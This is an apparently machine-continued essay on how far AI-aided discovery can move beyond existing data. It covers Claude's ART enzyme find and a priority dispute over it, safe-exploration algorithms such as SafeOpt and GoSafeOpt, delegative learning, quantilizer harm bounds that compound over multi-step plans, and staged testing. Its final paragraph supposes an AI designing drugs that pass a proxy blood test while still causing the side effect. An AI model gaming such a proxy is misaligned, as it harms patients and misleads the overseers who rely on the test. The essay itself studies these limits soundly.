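Some discoveries need no extrapolation because they are already in the data, unnoticed. Anthropic announced one in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents running on Claude spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of repeated DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. It sat next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

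Anthropic calls the system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and the company claims only the wider system as new. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what ART does, so it is too early to tell whether it is a variation on known biology or something different in kind.

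Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain how a search can miss a system like ART in the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The usual programs look for relatives of known systems and sort them by features that people chose beforehand, so an anomaly without those features goes unnoticed. The agent instead read the DNA directly, as a human expert might. It could still have found ART under a support constraint on its inputs, but a search restricted to familiar categories would probably have missed it.

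Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group made the same discovery earlier. He told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that his team had shared its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. According to a Russian summary, The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022. His group identified the associated RNA molecules over a year before the announcement, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes to Claude, and worries that they were used to train later models.

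Anthropic replies that it knows of no earlier published description of ART, that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biologists have no access to them. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre, because his work was unpublished. Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which the agent examines the sequences and recognizes the repeats. These are evidence of how the agent worked during the search, but they can't show what the model had already learned.

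The dispute makes little difference to how far ART lay from existing data, though it matters for credit and for judging how independently AI systems can do research. Even if the agent worked without Mestre's drafts, it found ART in existing sequences, and if it drew on them, the find was closer still to what people knew. If Mestre's account is correct, human experts could also reach the same result from the same data.

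### Where people have looked

Close to existing data, models have found better versions of things that already worked, mostly by combining changes that researchers had measured separately. They have found new sequences, folds and stable crystals much further from the data, because folding or being stable is a weaker requirement than being useful. The antibiotics, which have new structures but a familiar effect, fall in between. None of the designs did a job fundamentally different from any on record. That doesn't prove such a design is impossible, and Champion argues in *Strong Novelty Regained* that a model built on existing concepts can still lead scientists to revise them.

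A count of discoveries also reflects where people searched. Suppose one molecule in 100 is useful at every distance from the data, and laboratories test 10,000 nearby molecules and 100 distant ones. They will find about 100 useful molecules nearby and one far away, even though distance has no effect on usefulness. Hit rates, the share of tested molecules that prove useful, avoid this problem, but only where laboratories have run the tests. Laboratories test distant candidates less often because models give them less reason to expect success.

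No one can count the discoveries still to be made, and the choice of test hides some of them. The 2020 search ranked molecules by whether they would stop bacteria growing in a laboratory dish. A drug that cured infections by helping the immune system but had no effect on bacteria in a dish would have counted as a failure.

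## Widening the region step by step

A validated region can expand as new data come in. Each time a slightly higher dose succeeds in a single bed, the grower adds the result to her data and can go a little higher. A system that worked this way could stay inside its validated region at every step and still end up far from where it started. How far it can get depends on whether the intermediate steps succeed and on the resources needed to test each one.

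### SafeOpt on the grower's field

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for a system's best setting through experiments, each of which must give a result above a fixed safety threshold. SafeOpt needs a few settings already known to be safe and a limit on how steeply results can change from one setting to the next. Because of this limit, a good result at one setting is also evidence about nearby settings.

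After each experiment, SafeOpt works out the highest and lowest plausible value at each setting. It gets these confidence bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose error bars are narrow near tested settings and wide far from them. Let l(a) be the lower bound at a setting a in the safe set, h the threshold and L the steepest possible slope. A new setting b joins the safe set if, for at least one such a,

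l(a) − L · |a − b| ≥ h.

The left side is the worst-case result at b, which assumes that the value at a is as low as the data allow and that results fall as steeply as they can from a to b. SafeOpt then narrows the safe settings to those that might be the best and those where a good result would enlarge the safe set. It tests the one whose result is most uncertain.

Suppose the grower has promised a buyer an extra yield of at least 5 from every bed. Her readings are within 0.5 of the true yield, and a soil chemist has told her that yield can't change by more than 6 per unit of dose. She read 8.2 at a dose of 2, so the true yield there is at least 7.7, which is 2.7 above her threshold. A drop of 2.7 would take a dose increase of at least 2.7/6 = 0.45, so every dose up to 2.45 is safe. In the table, she keeps testing at the highest dose she knows is safe, rounded down to one decimal place,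 and her later readings happen to be exact.

| Dose tested | Reading | Lower bound | Margin above 5 | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 8.20 | 7.70 | 2.70 | 2.45 |
| 2.4 | 8.64 | 8.14 | 3.14 | 2.92 |
| 2.9 | 8.99 | 8.49 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| 3.4 | 8.84 | 8.34 | 3.34 | 3.96 |
| 3.9 | 8.19 | 7.69 | 2.69 | 4.35 |
| 4.3 | 7.31 | 6.81 | 1.81 | 4.60 |
| 4.6 | 6.44 | 5.94 | 0.94 | 4.76 |

With two new beds, she reaches a dose of 2.9 and a yield of 8.99, nearly the 9 she could not reach with a hard boundary at a dose of 2. She carries on because there might be a second, higher peak at a larger dose. She takes smaller steps as the yield falls and never goes past a dose of about 4.87. So she never tries 5.1, the best dose according to her fitted curve, where the real yield of 4.6 would have broken her promise.

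The safety of these steps depends on the chemist's slope limit. If something in the soil makes any dose above 2.5 kill the crop, yield falls there far more steeply than the limit allows, and the bed treated with 2.9 is lost. If the chemist is too cautious and gives a limit of 60 instead of 6, the first step is 0.045 units instead of 0.45. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* notes that most algorithms of this kind assume a known limit on how rough the unknown function can be, and that nobody has a clearly reliable way to obtain one. It proposes estimating the limit from data. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses no separate slope limit and accepts any setting whose lower confidence bound is above the threshold. But it still depends on an assumption about smoothness, which is built into the Gaussian process.

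### The best point that safe steps can reach

If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt guarantees with high probability that no experiment falls below the threshold and that the final setting is nearly as good as the best one that safe steps can reach. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the reachable settings as those found by starting with a safe setting, adding everything that measurements of a given precision could then show to be safe, and repeating this without end. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that the search finds all of these when the number of settings is finite, because as long as one is missing, a limited number of further experiments must add at least one. The search also can't go beyond what it would reach with perfect knowledge of the function. In the grower's case, the reachable settings extend to a dose of about 4.87,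 and perfect knowledge would extend them to 5.

The guarantee doesn't cover the best setting overall. Suppose that very large doses also kill a pest in the soil, so that the extra yield, after falling to 0 at a dose of 6, climbs back to 5 at a dose of 8 and reaches 12 at a dose of 10. A dose of 10 would keep her promise and give the highest yield. But she can't learn this by safe steps, because every dose between 5 and 8 yields too little. She will settle near a dose of 3 and a yield of 9, however many beds she plants. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) state formally that SafeOpt will never find the best setting if it isn't reachable from the starting set.

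Some gaps exist only because the measurements are imprecise. Suppose yield dips no lower than 5.3 between two good ranges, so every dose between them is safe. If readings are accurate only to 0.5, the grower's lower bound at the bottom of the dip is 4.8, and she has to stop. If she repeats the readings enough to cut the error to 0.1, the bound rises to 5.2 and she can continue. More precise measurement can therefore widen the region, and a better instrument would need fewer readings. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proposes a method based on this link between the region and the model. The method alternates between finding the largest safe zone and finding the least uncertain model, and it treats the point where the two balance as the goal of safe exploration.

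The number of settings is another obstacle. SafeOpt's inventors tried it on spinal cord stimulation, where a bad setting could hurt a patient. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui and colleagues, 2018) reports that a successor to SafeOpt optimized the same therapy safely in clinical experiments. But *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports that this family of methods, despite its real-world successes, can handle only a few parameters. The grower needed seven doses to cover her range for one nutrient. With ten nutrients at seven levels each, she would have about 282 million combinations.

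### Crossing a gap with a way back

SafeOpt chooses a setting and waits for the result, but engineers testing a robot can also watch the test and stop it. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this ability to stop a test to search beyond the gap. It first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting position. It then starts the robot in other positions and records which ones a known controller can recover from. Finally, it tries controllers that may be unsafe, and switches to a known one as soon as the robot nears the edge of the recorded positions. If a new controller finishes its run without a switch, it is safe, and SafeOpt can explore around it.

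GoSafe was tested on a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. It used 20 experiments in the first stage and 100 in the second. In the third stage it stopped most runs early, but it found a second safe region that SafeOpt could not have reached. The best controller there was only slightly better than the best one in the first region. The pole never fell with GoSafe. An ordinary method, which discourages failures but allows them, found an equally good controller within 28 experiments in one run, dropping the pole 10 times, and within 18 in another, dropping it 7 times. For a pole, those falls may be acceptable if they save 100 experiments.

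GoSafe becomes impractical once a system's state has more than about three dimensions. Sukhija and colleagues' GoSafeOpt gets around this by keeping a list of every state that the robot passed through during a safe run, together with the controller it was using. If the robot is ever in one of those states again, the same controller will keep it safe. During a risky test, GoSafeOpt continues only while the list contains a state and controller for which

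l ≥ L · (d + Ξ).

Here l is the controller's guaranteed safety margin, d is the distance from the robot's current state to the listed state, Ξ is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement, and L is the most the margin can shrink per unit of distance. Suppose a listed controller keeps an arm at least 20 cm from a wall and L is 2. If the current state is 4 cm from the listed state and can move 3 cm before the next measurement, L · (d + Ξ) is 14 cm, which is within the 20 cm margin, so the test continues. If the current state is 8 cm away instead, the result is 22 cm, which exceeds the margin, so the robot switches to a backup.

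In simulation, a robot arm had to reach a target, and SafeOpt could barely improve on its starting controller in 200 experiments. GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best result from a full grid search. On average, 99.9% of its experiments were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. On a real arm that had to follow a path near a wall, both GoSafeOpt and a version of SafeOpt for larger problems had no failures in three runs of 50 experiments, and GoSafeOpt found the better controller. That controller set two of the three parameters to 1.2, compared with the manufacturer's value of 1.0. Since 1.2 was the highest value the team allowed, better settings may lie beyond it.

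These methods assume that people can supply a safe starting controller, a limit on how steeply safety can change, and a limit on how far the system can move between measurements. They also assume that measurement noise behaves regularly and that the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next. Safety must depend on the worst moment of a run, such as the arm's closest approach to the wall, and not on damage that builds up. Sukhija and colleagues admit that such assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They used a simulator to choose suitable values and then adjusted some of them through safe experiments on the arm.

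Even when all this holds, some good solutions stay out of reach. GoSafe can find the best controller only if that controller's path stays among states from which a backup is known to work. If the path passes through unfamiliar states, GoSafe will interrupt each trial before it can measure how well the controller performs, though it may try the controller again once it has more backups.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts a weaker guarantee instead. Its method can search several separate regions at once because it may count a setting as safe when the *upper* confidence bound clears the threshold. By the paper's formula, a test that uses an upper bound one standard deviation above the prediction guarantees only a 16% probability of safety. To guarantee 95% at each step, the bound has to be 1.64 standard deviations below the prediction,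 which makes the test pessimistic again. If each step had an independent 5% chance of failure, a run of 100 steps would have a 0.6% chance of avoiding failure. The paper argues in defence that, in many applications, a fair share of randomly chosen settings are safe.

The grower has no backup controller, because she can't remove fertilizer once a crop has absorbed it. A doctor can stop a drug at the first symptoms, which helps if the symptoms come early and the damage heals.

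### Asking a mentor

When a single mistake can be permanent, a learner's own caution is not enough. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two worlds. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 each time, while action b leads to a state with no reward forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in may trap itself with its first move, and no algorithm does well in both. Most known performance guarantees avoid this problem by assuming either that there are no traps or that a learner that falls into one takes a loss and starts afresh on the next attempt.

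Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every situation it must take the best long-term action with a probability greater than ε, which may be small. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor's habits, and drops those whose probability becomes very low. From time to time it draws one at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. It takes each action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take the same action in that situation. Otherwise it hands the decision to the advisor.

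Suppose that in some situation an advisor takes action A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and never takes D. If C is the best of the first three, the agent must delegate to the advisor until it has good evidence that the advisor sometimes chooses C, which may take a few hundred requests. After that it can choose C every time. The agent can therefore become much better than its advisor. Kosoy points out that where no action is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random is good enough.

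If the agent plans over a horizon 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's bound on the number of requests grows only tenfold, and the bound on the agent's average loss falls to a tenth. The number of hypotheses is a more serious problem. Ten times as many hypotheses raise the bound on the loss about 32-fold, and offsetting that increase requires a horizon about a million times longer. The proof covers only finite lists of hypotheses, states and actions, so it describes how such an agent could work but does not provide one that could be put in charge of a laboratory.

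If the agent's hypotheses correctly describe an advisor who never takes action D, the agent will never take it either, even if D is safe and twice as good as C. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the advisor sometimes takes the best action. That assumption fails when the best action is an invention that no advisor would try. The pessimistic agent described earlier has much the same limit, because it leaves its mentor to try anything new first.

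An agent can still combine 20 actions that an advisor has taken in 20 different situations into a sequence that may be new. The region can also grow as advisors learn. After reading the agent's results, a chemist may try a reaction she would never have tried last year, and that reaction then enters the agent's region. In this arrangement, humans are the first to try actions outside the region, as scientists already do, and the region grows at the speed of human judgement. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this arrangement because the theorem assumes an advisor with fixed habits.

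### Rounds of antibody design

Laboratories that design proteins widen their regions in rounds. They test a batch of designs, train the model on the results, and use it to choose the next batch. *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning* (Frey and colleagues, 2025) describes four such rounds by a team at the drug company Genentech, on antibodies against four medically important proteins. The team started with antibodies from immunized animals and other sources, and designed and tested over 1,800 variants. For every target, it found variants that bound 3 to 100 times better.

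That comes to about 110 variants per target in each round, similar to the number in each of CABBI's four rounds of enzyme work. If the gains were equal in every round, the antibodies improved by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2 per round and CABBI's enzymes by 2 to 3.1. A tenfold or hundredfold improvement can therefore come from a series of modest steps, each starting from measured proteins. The GB1 designs, made in one jump, stopped being reliable after about 10 mutations. If a laboratory could move five mutations further in each round, it would reach 20 after four rounds, with new measurements in each round.

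Genentech's Aviv Regev told Drug Discovery and Development that one of the company's models did about 54 times better than an approach in which expert chemists chose which molecules to make. She said it also recommended new platforms "that were not imagined by the experts". These are the company's claims about its own work, but they suggest that a loop of this kind can depart from expert habits while staying within the range its data covers.

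These laboratories don't need SafeOpt's guarantee, because an antibody that fails in a test tube harms nobody and wastes only some money and a place in the batch. A team can include a few designs in each batch that are very unlike those already tested, and so jump over a gap, as the ordinary method did with the pole. Safe steps are needed when the experiment itself can do damage, for example in a patient or a power station.

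Testing in rounds has a different weakness because it depends on measurable progress. If a protein becomes useful only when ten particular changes occur together, and the first nine make no measurable difference, every round before the last gives the same result. Those results give the model no basis for choosing the right nine changes over any others. Radically new solutions may often be like this, though nobody has measured how often. If an intermediate version works even slightly, further rounds can improve it.

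### Twenty quantilized steps

Widening a region with a quantilizer keeps each choice close to ordinary behaviour, but the factor in its bound on harm can multiply over a series of choices. With q = 0.1, the factor is 10 for one choice and 10²⁰ for a plan of 20 steps. If ordinary behaviour caused a disaster once in a billion plans, the bound on the chance of disaster would reach 100% after nine steps.

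The worst case is possible. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular actions in a row, and a human has a 10% chance of taking each one. Humans then cause the disaster once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the quantilizer's estimates rank those actions highest, it takes all 20 with certainty, although none of them looks unusual. The factors multiply in the same way when developers use each round's output as the new base distribution, as with the resets of ProRL's reference model.

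Not every harm multiplies, though. Suppose each action does its own damage regardless of what came before, and earlier choices don't affect which situations come later. The expected damage of each step is then at most 10 times the ordinary level, so the total over 20 steps is at most 10 times the ordinary total. The factor of 10²⁰ applies to outcomes that depend on a combination of steps, which include most inventions and most disasters that somebody would have to plan.

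*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses part of the problem by quantilizing the whole policy instead of each action. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty hidden in the rewards and limits the total penalty. The best policy under this limit can be a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But because the penalties attach to states and actions, they can account for a disaster that depends on the whole sequence of states and actions only if the state records enough of the history.

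Developers could also divide one factor for the whole plan among its steps. If a plan of 20 steps may be at most 10 times as harmful as usual, each step can have a factor of 10^(1/20), or about 1.12. That corresponds to q = 0.89, so the AI would rule out the worst 11% of actions at each step and otherwise imitate people. This keeps the guarantee, but a discovery that people make once in a million plans would turn up at most once in 100,000.

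The remaining reply is to test between rounds. Suppose the base distribution causes an accident once in a million uses. After one round with q = 0.1, the bound on the accident rate rises to one in 100,000. If tests then show that the real rate is still below one in a million, the next round can start from that figure, and the factors no longer multiply across rounds. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million uses without an accident, which is feasible for software in a sandbox but not for surgery.

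### Harms that a small test misses

Other fields already widen their validated regions in stages. The first people to take a new drug usually get a very small dose, and doctors raise it only after checking on the previous group. Test pilots fly a new aircraft slowly and gently at first, and compare its behaviour with predictions before they go faster. Both methods allow for models being least reliable at the edge of the validated region, and they have produced novel drugs and aircraft.

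They also show what small tests can't find. If a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a case. If the side effect takes ten years to appear, a two-year trial can't detect it, however many people take part. Some harms appear only at scale. Run-off from a thousand farms can kill the fish in the nearest lake, even if run-off from the grower's single bed leaves no trace there.

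GoSafeOpt's assumptions explicitly exclude slow harms. Sukhija and colleagues explain that if safety depends on a cost that accumulates, the parts of a run before and after a switch to the backup can each be safe while the whole run is unsafe. SafeOpt's rule likewise relies on measured results, so if the grower measures only yield, every bed can pass while the lake is being damaged.

Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls present AI safety tests "spot checks" because they judge a system in general from particular cases. He wants a guardrail that assesses each case as it arises and estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm, given that several theories may fit past data but predict different futures. This guardrail could catch a slow harm that no test had shown, but only if at least one of those theories predicts it.

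Slower expansion gives delayed harms time to appear before many more people are exposed. Suppose a harm shows up ten years after exposure. If use of the product doubles every year, it will have grown about 1,000-fold by the time the first cases appear. If use doubles every five years, it will have grown fourfold. People can also take the reversible steps first and keep watching for harms after release. None of these measures works for a step that is irreversible even on a small scale, such as releasing an organism that can reproduce in the wild. People can only trust a prediction that such a step is safe or decide not to take it.

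### When testing is slower than design

Step-by-step widening can go only as fast as the tests. Twist Bioscience (2025), which sells synthetic DNA to antibody designers, gives typical times for one round. A generative model produces designs in milliseconds, and ranking them takes minutes. Making the DNA takes two to four working days, and screening the candidates takes about four weeks. A laboratory on this schedule can complete about 11 rounds a year. A model a thousand times faster would not change that number, and making the DNA instantly would raise it only to 13.

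Twist benefits from making its part of the process look short, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. The imbalance also affects the choice between constrained and free search. If a better AI system mainly produces more proposals, most will wait to be tested, and a developer will feel growing pressure to skip the tests and trust the model.

Tests can become more informative, however. SafeOpt chooses each experiment for what it will reveal, and a good model could help a laboratory get the same improvement in two rounds instead of four. Many tests can run side by side, as the hundred or so variants in each antibody round did. Knowing a system's structure helps even more, as with the machine whose ten components didn't interact. A simulator can replace some experiments, although the optimizer can then exploit its errors.

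Waiting times are harder to reduce. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand times as many drugs in a year as one can, but they still need ten years to observe a side effect that takes ten years to appear. Researchers can instead look for an early sign, such as a change in the blood that usually comes before the side effect. But an early sign is a proxy, and a system that designs drugs to pass the blood test may find one that causes the side effect without changing the blood.
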